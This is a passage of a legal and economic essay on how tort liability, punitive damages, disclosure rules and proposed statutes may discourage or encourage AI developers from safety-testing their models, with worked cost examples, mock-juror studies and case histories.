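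He also thinks this temptation may be greater for AI developers than for most makers of dangerous products. US agencies can require carmakers and chemical companies to test their products or report hazards, but he sees no comparable system for AI. The new state laws on catastrophic risk fill part of this gap, but they give a company little reason to test how its chatbot treats suicidal users.

In the 1990s, legal scholars made a similar argument about toxic chemicals. A worker with cancer had to prove that a chemical could cause that cancer in people, which often took years of research that only the manufacturer had much reason to fund. A manufacturer that did no research could win because nobody knew whether its chemical caused the cancer. In *Eliminating General Causation* (1997), Margaret Berger proposed that courts drop this requirement and hold companies liable for failing to develop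 and share important information about risks. In *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (1997), Wendy Wagner proposed that courts presume causation if a manufacturer had skipped basic safety tests, unless it could prove otherwise.

Not testing protects a chatbot developer less than it protected the chemical manufacturers. A grieving family often has a record of the conversation, and an expert can run the omitted test years later if the developer kept the model. The comparison with chemicals fits better when nobody can tell which model caused the harm. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a cyberattack carried out with a model that anyone can download. If the attackers had used the model on the developer's own servers, investigators might have been able to identify it from the logs. A developer that thinks only about proof of causation therefore has a reason to make its model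 downloadable, even though that is the riskier form of release.

### A test that is worth running but does not pay

Suppose a developer can test a new model for a particular flaw for $2 million. The model has a 10% chance of having the flaw, which would cause $100 million of harm and cost $60 million to fix completely. Testing the model, and fixing the flaw if it is found, would cost $2 million plus 10% of $60 million, or $8 million on average. Without the test, the expected harm is $10 million. The test is therefore worth running, and a developer that skipped it would be negligent under the Hand formula.

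The developer pays for the harm, however, only if somebody sues and wins. If an untested flaw leads to liability 30% of the time, not testing costs the developer $3 million on average. A developer that cared only about money would not test. In general, testing pays if:

q > (c + pF) / pH

Here q is the chance that an untested flaw leads to liability, c is the cost of the test, p is the chance of a flaw, F is the cost of the fix and H is the harm. In the example, q would have to exceed 80%.

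A chance of only 30% is plausible even when the developer is negligent every time, because some victims never learn that an AI model played a part, and others cannot prove it without evidence that the skipped test might have supplied.

Testing is more likely to save a developer money when the flaw is cheap to fix. If the developer could remove the flaw for $5 million by changing the system prompt, testing would cost $2.5 million on average and would save money even at a 30% chance of liability. Lawsuits are therefore most likely to discourage tests whose results might force a developer to retrain a model or cancel a launch. The example also leaves out other reasons to test. Customers or staff may demand results, and a test can show how to improve the product.

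Punitive damages for known flaws have two opposing effects. One is to give a developer that has found a flaw more reason to fix it. Suppose the fix costs $60 million, and the developer expects a 30% chance of having to pay $100 million in compensatory damages if it leaves the flaw in place. Its expected liability is $30 million, so leaving the flaw is cheaper. If a jury would add $200 million in punitive damages, the expected liability rises to $90 million, so the developer fixes the flaw.

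The same $200 million in punitive damages can discourage testing if fixes sometimes fail. Suppose the fix works nine times out of ten, and the test record guarantees liability when the fix fails. A developer that tests then has a 1% chance of finding the flaw, trying to fix it and still causing $100 million of harm. Compensation adds $1 million to the average cost of testing, bringing it to $9 million, which is still less than the $10 million of harm expected without the test. Punitive damages add another $2 million, bringing the cost to $11 million, so testing costs the developer more than not testing, even if every untested flaw leads to full compensation.

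That calculation assumes that juries would punish a developer that spent $60 million trying to fix the flaw, but they would have little reason to, because such a company has hardly shown conscious disregard. Still, a nervous legal department may not count on the jury to agree. If it put the chance of punitive damages at one in four, testing would cost $9.5 million and would be financially worthwhile only if an untested flaw almost always led to liability.

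### Why strict liability is only a partial cure

One response is to make developers strictly liable for the harm their models cause. Claimants would no longer need to prove negligence, so the chance of liability for an untested flaw would rise. If it rose from 30% to 90%, the developer in the example would test.

Ramakrishnan doubts that strict liability would remove the deterrent to testing. Evidence that a developer knew of a danger would still expose the developer to punitive damages, and might lead a jury to award more for pain and suffering. Legislatures could abolish both kinds of award, but compensation for medical bills and lost earnings alone may be too small to make companies careful.

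He also argues that strict liability makes evidence of causation more dangerous to the developer. Under negligence law, a developer whose test shows that its model can cause harm may still win by proving that it took care. Strict liability removes that defence, so the developer has more reason to avoid the evidence. In the case of the downloadable model, a jury applying negligence law could also blame the developer for choosing a release that made attacks harder to trace, a deterrent that strict liability lacks.

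The economists Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell reached a more favourable conclusion about strict liability in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (2012). In their model, companies decide whether to learn about their products' risks. They investigate more if disclosure is voluntary, because they can withhold unfavourable findings. Mandatory disclosure tells customers everything the companies know, but it also leads companies to investigate less. Either rule can be better for society, including under negligence law. Under strict liability, the two rules work equally well, because a company that must pay for the harm gains nothing by hiding the risk.

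The main difference between the two accounts is that Polinsky and Shavell assume a strictly liable company pays for the harm it causes, while Ramakrishnan is concerned with harm that nobody can trace to the company. Strict liability should therefore work better for a chatbot whose company stores its conversations than for a model that hackers run on their own computers.

Their result also suggests that a disclosure law requiring developers to publish a summary of every catastrophic risk assessment may lead them to carry out fewer assessments, or choose easier ones, unless the law also sets a minimum amount of testing.

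Neither form of liability works well when the harm exceeds what the developer can pay. If the developer in the example had only $50 million, not testing would cost it $5 million on average even if it were certain to be held liable for any harm. That is less than the $8 million cost of testing and fixing. Ramakrishnan thinks negligence law works somewhat better in such cases, because even a nearly insolvent company can improve its chances of avoiding liability by taking care.

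### How mock jurors treated companies that had studied a risk

The economist W. Kip Viscusi tested whether jurors punish a company for having analysed a danger. His two experiments, summarised in *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions* (Viscusi 2015), involved 489 and 206 adults eligible for jury service. In the first, participants read about a carmaker that had kept its old electrical design, although spending $40 million on a safer one could have prevented ten expected deaths. Courts had already awarded the victims' families $800,000 in compensation, and participants decided whether to add punitive damages. The second experiment varied the company's explanation of its analysis.

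| What the company had done | Favoured punitive damages | Median award |
|---|---|---|
| No analysis; it thought any risk was small | 85% | $1 million |
| Compared costs and benefits, valuing each life at $800,000 | About the same | $3.5 million |
| Did the same, using the safety regulator's value of $3 million | No fewer | $10 million |
| Had an engineer's analysis but did not use it | 89% | $3 million |
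| Explained that similar analyses had led to other safety improvements | 76% | $1 million |

The company that valued lives most highly received the largest penalty. Viscusi suggests that jurors treated its $3 million figure as a starting point that their award had to exceed. *Corporate Risk Analysis*, his original account of the first experiment, had reported that even a sound analysis did not make punitive damages less likely.

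These results support the worry about records, but mainly as to the size of the award, since 85% of participants still awarded punitive damages against the company that did no analysis. The best explanation of an analysis brought the median award back to $1 million. It may also have made punitive damages less likely (76% of participants awarded them, compared with 85%), but with about 100 people in each group, a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in ten.

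The experiments also concern a different decision from the one a safety tester faces. Every company in them had declined to make the product safer. None had found and fixed a flaw or deliberately avoided a test. The results therefore apply more to a release committee that writes down why it rejected a precaution than to the engineer who measured the failure rate.

However, if that committee wrote down the Hand formula calculation for the imaginary chatbot, a lawyer could read it to a jury as proof that the company had put a price on the lives of suicidal users.

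MacCoun, in *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, replied that Viscusi's finding was unsurprising given the public anger over the Ford Pinto. Vidmar (2004) made a broader criticism in *Experimental Simulations and Tort Reform*, which examined a group of mock-juror studies by Viscusi and other scholars. Exxon had funded much of the research and cited it in its own litigation. Vidmar objected that the scenarios were very short, favoured the plaintiff and left out information a real jury would hear, such as the defendant's arguments about damages.

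Vidmar also pointed out that real punitive awards are uncommon. Florida's state courts averaged about 23 a year between 1989 and 1998, and only about 7% of them, fewer than two a year, were in product liability cases. In a comparison Viscusi reported in *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts*, judges, who can reduce a jury's award, also made fewer errors about risk than jurors.

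Real cases are harder to interpret than the experiments. In 1999, a Los Angeles jury ordered General Motors to pay $4.8 billion in punitive damages over a Chevrolet Malibu that caught fire after a crash. The trial judge later cut the award to about $1.1 billion. Jurors had seen a 1973 memo in which a GM engineer calculated that preventing such fires was worth about $2.20 per new car. Moving the fuel tank would have cost $8.59. But the engineer had valued each life at only $200,000. Viscusi calculates that the benefit was $77 per car at the $7 million per life that economists were using by the time of the trial. The jury may therefore have been punishing GM for a bad decision rather than for having studied the question.

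GM's later behaviour is consistent with the deterrence argument. For years it failed to recall cars with a faulty ignition switch that could cut the engine and disable the airbags. Viscusi found no sign that GM had analysed the costs and benefits of a repair. He suspects that the company had learned from earlier verdicts to avoid such analyses, though he says nobody has established the link. Staying quiet did not save GM money. A recall would have cost an estimated $100 million, and in 2015 the company agreed to pay $900 million to settle a criminal investigation.

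### Whether AI developers have tested less

There is little direct evidence about AI developers, and much of it comes from Meta's social media business. In March 2026, less than a day after the New Mexico verdict, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google liable for defective design and failure to warn. Bloomberg Government's *Meta, Google Cases Rewrite Playbook, Sidestep Free Speech Shield* attributes the plaintiffs' success largely to evidence of what the companies had done internally.

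Meta hired social scientists more than a decade ago, partly to show that it took the risks of its products seriously. Vanian (2026) observed in *Meta’s court losses spell potential trouble for AI research, consumer safety* that their work can now become a liability. Since Facebook's research was leaked in 2021, concern has grown that some companies may cut sensitive studies or restrict access to their data, according to The National CIO Review's *Meta’s Court Losses Put AI Governance Under New Pressure*. This is a prediction, and nobody has yet measured a decline in testing.

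The verdicts also give companies a reason to be honest about their research. Brian Boland, a former Facebook executive who testified in both trials, told Vanian that the internal findings seemed to contradict how Meta portrayed itself in public. A company can resolve that contradiction by changing what it says or by fixing the product. Stopping the research would also avoid the contradiction, but the company would then have no good answer when asked why it did not look.

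The best-documented sign that legal fears can affect research is the dispute over the advice Meta's lawyers gave its researchers. Meta denies that anyone deleted findings, and the dispute concerned studies of users, not tests of AI models.

Some evidence suggests that liability can encourage testing. In October 2025, two months after Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI, the company announced that it would add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to the standard tests it runs before releasing a model. The lawsuit may have contributed to this decision, although regulators, journalists and users were also putting pressure on OpenAI. If it did, liability led to more testing of a danger that the public already knew about. Cases where liability discouraged testing are harder to observe, because a company that decides against a test on a cautious lawyer's advice leaves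 little evidence of the decision.

VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Behind the Curtain*, predict that lawyers in countless AI cases will draw on a "historic paper trail". A developer that stopped testing now could not remove its earlier results from that record, and it would find it especially hard to explain why it had stopped running a test.

### Testing as a defence

Not all lawyers who advise AI companies recommend silence. In Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Order Can’t Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* (2026), Lena Kempe, who counsels technology companies, tells developers to record their test results, calling them "a crucial defense" against lawsuits and investigations. OpenAI used its tests this way in its answer to the Raines' lawsuit. Ramakrishnan reviewed AI developers' responses to lawsuits over dangerous model behaviour. In each case, the developer said it had taken reasonable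 precautions, and none argued that the behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent.

A court might treat a developer's failure to test as negligence or even wilful blindness. Ramakrishnan adds that negligence law helps a company's own lawyers persuade executives to test well, because good testing may protect the company in court.

Kierans and colleagues argue that thorough documentation reduces liability for responsible developers. They cite research on nuclear security in which judges, lawyers and insurers said that good records of how a company manages risk can reduce its legal exposure and help it get insurance and finance. They contrast this with Japan before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, where researchers found a habit of "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge despite formal compliance.

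Nuclear operators, however, need a licence to run a plant, and inspectors check their work, whereas a chatbot developer can launch without a licence or inspections. Documentation clearly helps a company that tests, finds a problem and deals with it. Whether it helps a company facing an expensive flaw that victims are unlikely to trace, as in the worked example, is less clear. The defence reduces the legal risk of testing, and the duty to test increases the legal risk of not knowing about a flaw, but both operate only if a case reaches court.

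### Comparing the remedies

Lawmakers can protect developers that test, penalise those that do not, or require testing. The table compares seven existing or proposed rules, including two bills that would shield developers from some lawsuits, Illinois's SB 3444 and the federal RISE Act.

| Rule | What the company must do | What the rule rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Texas's AI law | Discover its own violation, for example by red-teaming | Finding faults, but not clearly fixing them |
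| US lenders' self-test privilege | Test voluntarily and correct likely violations | Finding and fixing faults |
| Viscusi's safe harbour | Analyse costs and benefits by federal methods | Analysing known risks and adopting worthwhile precautions |
| Illinois SB 3444 (not enacted) | Publish safety reports and avoid recklessness | Mostly paperwork |
| Federal RISE Act (not enacted) | Publish known failures and keep the list current | Disclosing faults already found |
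| Extra damages for failing to investigate | Look for harm or hire independent evaluators | Searching for faults, if courts judge the quality of the search |
| Mandatory outside testing | Submit to the required tests | Finding the faults that the tests cover |

### Protecting companies that find their own faults

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, protects a defendant that discovers its own violation through testing, "including adversarial testing or red-team testing". This gives companies a reason to look for faults, but the defence does not expressly require them to fix what they find. The AI law Colorado passed in 2024 offered a defence only to companies that both discovered and cured a violation. A Texas court might also require a cure by reading the defence together with the part of the act that gives companies 60 days to cure a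 violation before the attorney general can sue.

The Texas defence will rarely matter to a developer deciding whether to test a chatbot. It applies only to suits by the attorney general under that act, and the act's rule on self-harm applies only when someone intends a system to encourage self-harm. A developer that finds an accidental flaw has probably not broken that rule, so it would not need the defence. A family could still use the test results in a negligence suit.

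US lenders have stronger protection. Since 1996, federal law has let them withhold the results of certain discrimination tests from regulators and loan applicants. A bank might, for example, send pairs of testers, one Black and one white, to ask about the same loan. The privilege applies only if the test is voluntary and produces new information, and if the bank takes appropriate corrective action when it finds that a violation probably occurred. The bank loses the privilege if it uses the results in its own defence. Even when the privilege applies, the bank must disclose that it ran the test and how.

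A similar rule for AI would reward developers for fixing the flaws they find. In the imaginary chatbot case, the committee refused the fix, so the developer would have had to hand over the report of 10 March. If the committee had instead ordered a fix that worked, the developer could have kept the report private. The difficult case is a reasonable fix that fails, because a person injured by the remaining flaw would lose some of the best evidence about it, and engineers at other companies might never learn of the problem.

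Legislatures could limit that loss by letting claimants use test results to prove a defect, but not to seek punitive damages from a developer that genuinely tried to fix it. In the worked example, this would reduce the cost of testing from $11 million to $9 million without taking compensation from anyone or hiding evidence of what the model does. Courts would have to decide which attempts were genuine, but they already consider such evidence when deciding whether a company consciously disregarded a danger.

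Viscusi's own proposal concerns analyses of whether a precaution is worth its cost. A company could show the jury an analysis finding that a precaution cost more than it was worth, provided the company had followed the government's procedures and valued lives as the US Department of Transportation does. In 2015, the department valued preventing one expected death at $9.1 million. A claimant could not introduce the analysis first. A company that rejected a precaution its analysis favoured would get no protection.

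The proposal works better for cars than for AI. Carmakers can use decades of crash data to estimate how many deaths a design change would prevent. An AI developer may have only a failure rate from difficult test conversations and a guess about how often a harmful reply leads to a death. If that guess is ten times too low, many worthwhile precautions will look too expensive, however carefully the developer values each life. A legislature that adopted the idea for AI would need an independent party to check the developer's risk estimates.

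### Shields for companies that publish reports

Other proposals would protect developers from liability if they publish certain documents. Illinois's SB 3444, a 2026 bill, would have shielded developers of the most expensive models from liability for critical harms, such as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or $1 billion in property damage. The shield would have covered only developers that published safety and transparency reports and did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly. Illinois instead enacted SB 315, which has no such shield.

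This kind of shield could make a developer less willing to test. A company that discovered a flaw and released the model anyway might lose its protection, because knowledge of a danger is strong evidence of recklessness, while a company that published a report on weak tests and never discovered the flaw would have a good chance of keeping it. In the worked example, the shield could reduce the cost of not testing from $3 million to almost nothing. The developer would still have some reason to test if courts treated a failure to run obvious tests as reckless, but the bill did not require testing of any particular quality for the shield to apply.

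Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the RISE Act in June 2025. It would protect developers from many suits over errors made when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use AI to serve clients. Developers would have to publish technical documentation that includes known failures and update it within 30 days of finding a new failure. They would get no protection for recklessness or wilful misconduct. Congress has not enacted the bill.

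The RISE Act would do more than SB 3444 to reward candour, because a developer that hid a known failure would lose its protection from liability. A doctor who read that a model often misjudged doses for children could check those answers. But the duty to disclose covers only failures that the developer knows about, and a developer that tests less has fewer to publish. If developers also had to state which tests they ran, on how many cases and with what results, a hospital could at least see how thoroughly they had tested.

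Kierans and colleagues suggest a different bargain, based on the 1957 Price-Anderson Act, which caps the nuclear industry's liability for accidents. A federal body would certify developers that documented their risks well, and a cap on liability could encourage them to take part. The cap would need to come with demanding tests because it could remove the financial incentive to test. In the worked example, a $50 million cap would make testing unprofitable even if every flaw led to liability, just as insolvency would.

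### Making ignorance more expensive

Another way for the law to encourage testing is to make it more expensive not to test. Wagner's presumption would do this by making harm from an untested product easier to prove. If it raised the chance of liability in the worked example from 30% to 90%, not testing would cost the developer $9 million on average, so the developer would test. The presumption is fairest when a developer skipped a test that would have answered the disputed question. It would be unfair to presume that a model caused a cyberattack merely because its developer had not tested its responses to teenagers.

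Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures consider extra damages against a developer that injured someone and had not taken reasonable steps to discover and disclose the harm, or had not hired competent, independent evaluators to investigate such risks periodically. After a catastrophe, directors and officers could be personally liable for the company's failure to hire outside evaluators. He also raises the possibility of penalizing a developer that caused a catastrophe after omitting a precaution that a comparable rival used, if that precaution could plausibly have prevented the catastrophe.

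Economists have a formula for the size of such penalties, which Viscusi adapts to fatal accidents. If a company expects to pay for only some of the harm it causes, courts should divide the damages by the chance that it will have to pay. At a 30% chance, a developer that caused $100 million of harm would pay about $333 million. The developer in the worked example would need a smaller penalty than that, because an extra $167 million in damages would make not testing as expensive as testing. At a 10% chance, the extra damages needed would rise to $700 million, which many companies could not pay.

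Juries may apply the formula poorly. In a second experiment reported in *Punitive Damages* (Viscusi 2002), mock jurors were unwilling or unable to follow instructions designed to produce efficient awards. A statute that set a fixed multiple for failing to investigate would be easier to apply, but it would ignore that victims are more likely to discover some kinds of harm than others.

Extra damages could also encourage superficial testing if the law were too easy to satisfy. A developer might hire a friendly evaluator, give it two days and file the report. Courts could prevent this by asking whether a competent investigation would probably have found the flaw. Personal liability for directors would make them take that question seriously, but it might also lead them to approve expensive tests that find nothing, just to protect themselves.

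Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* describes a bipartisan push by senators in autumn 2026 for broader liability, both civil and criminal, for the makers and users of advanced models when those models are misused. The senators argued that this would give companies more incentive to prevent attacks by rogue agents. Civil liability would do so if victims could trace the attack. Criminal liability often depends on what a defendant knew, so it could give executives a new reason not to ask for a test unless the law also punished deliberate ignorance.

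### Requiring somebody else to look

Ramakrishnan concludes that no adjustment to liability is likely to remove the incentive to stay ignorant, and that the law must require developers to investigate, with independent parties checking that they do. If the test in the worked example were required, the developer would have to spend the $2 million whatever it expected to find, so it could no longer save money by not knowing. If the test revealed the flaw, the developer would compare the $60 million fix with the liability it would face for ignoring a documented danger. If it thought a claimant would then win 70% of the time, that liability would average $70 million, so it would make the repair.

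This depends on the evaluator testing the model itself. Illinois's compliance audits will mainly reward accurate paperwork. An outside evaluator that ran thousands of long conversations with the chatbot could find a danger the developer had left out of its framework.

The evaluator also needs protection from the developer it evaluates. If the developer can switch to a more lenient evaluator next year, the current one has a reason to find fewer problems. A government agency could assign evaluators, or pay them from a fee charged to every developer. The law could also make results available to injured people after a set delay, so that the developer has time to fix weaknesses that attackers might exploit.

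Independent researchers can find faults in AI models, but many fear that a developer will close their accounts or sue them for breaking its terms of use. Shayne Longpre and colleagues, in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), asked developers to promise not to do either to people who test models in good faith and disclose flaws responsibly. This safe harbour protects the researcher, not the developer. It also makes it harder for a developer to remain ignorant of a danger, because a researcher's report gives it notice.

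An agency can require only the tests it knows to ask for, and much of the expertise needed to discover new dangers is inside the companies. Even with mandatory tests, an engineer who suspects a new kind of failure has to persuade a manager to investigate it, and the manager may worry about how a lawyer could use the results. A privilege modelled on the lenders' rule would be most useful for these exploratory tests, because the developer has no duty to run them and could earn the protection only by correcting what it found.
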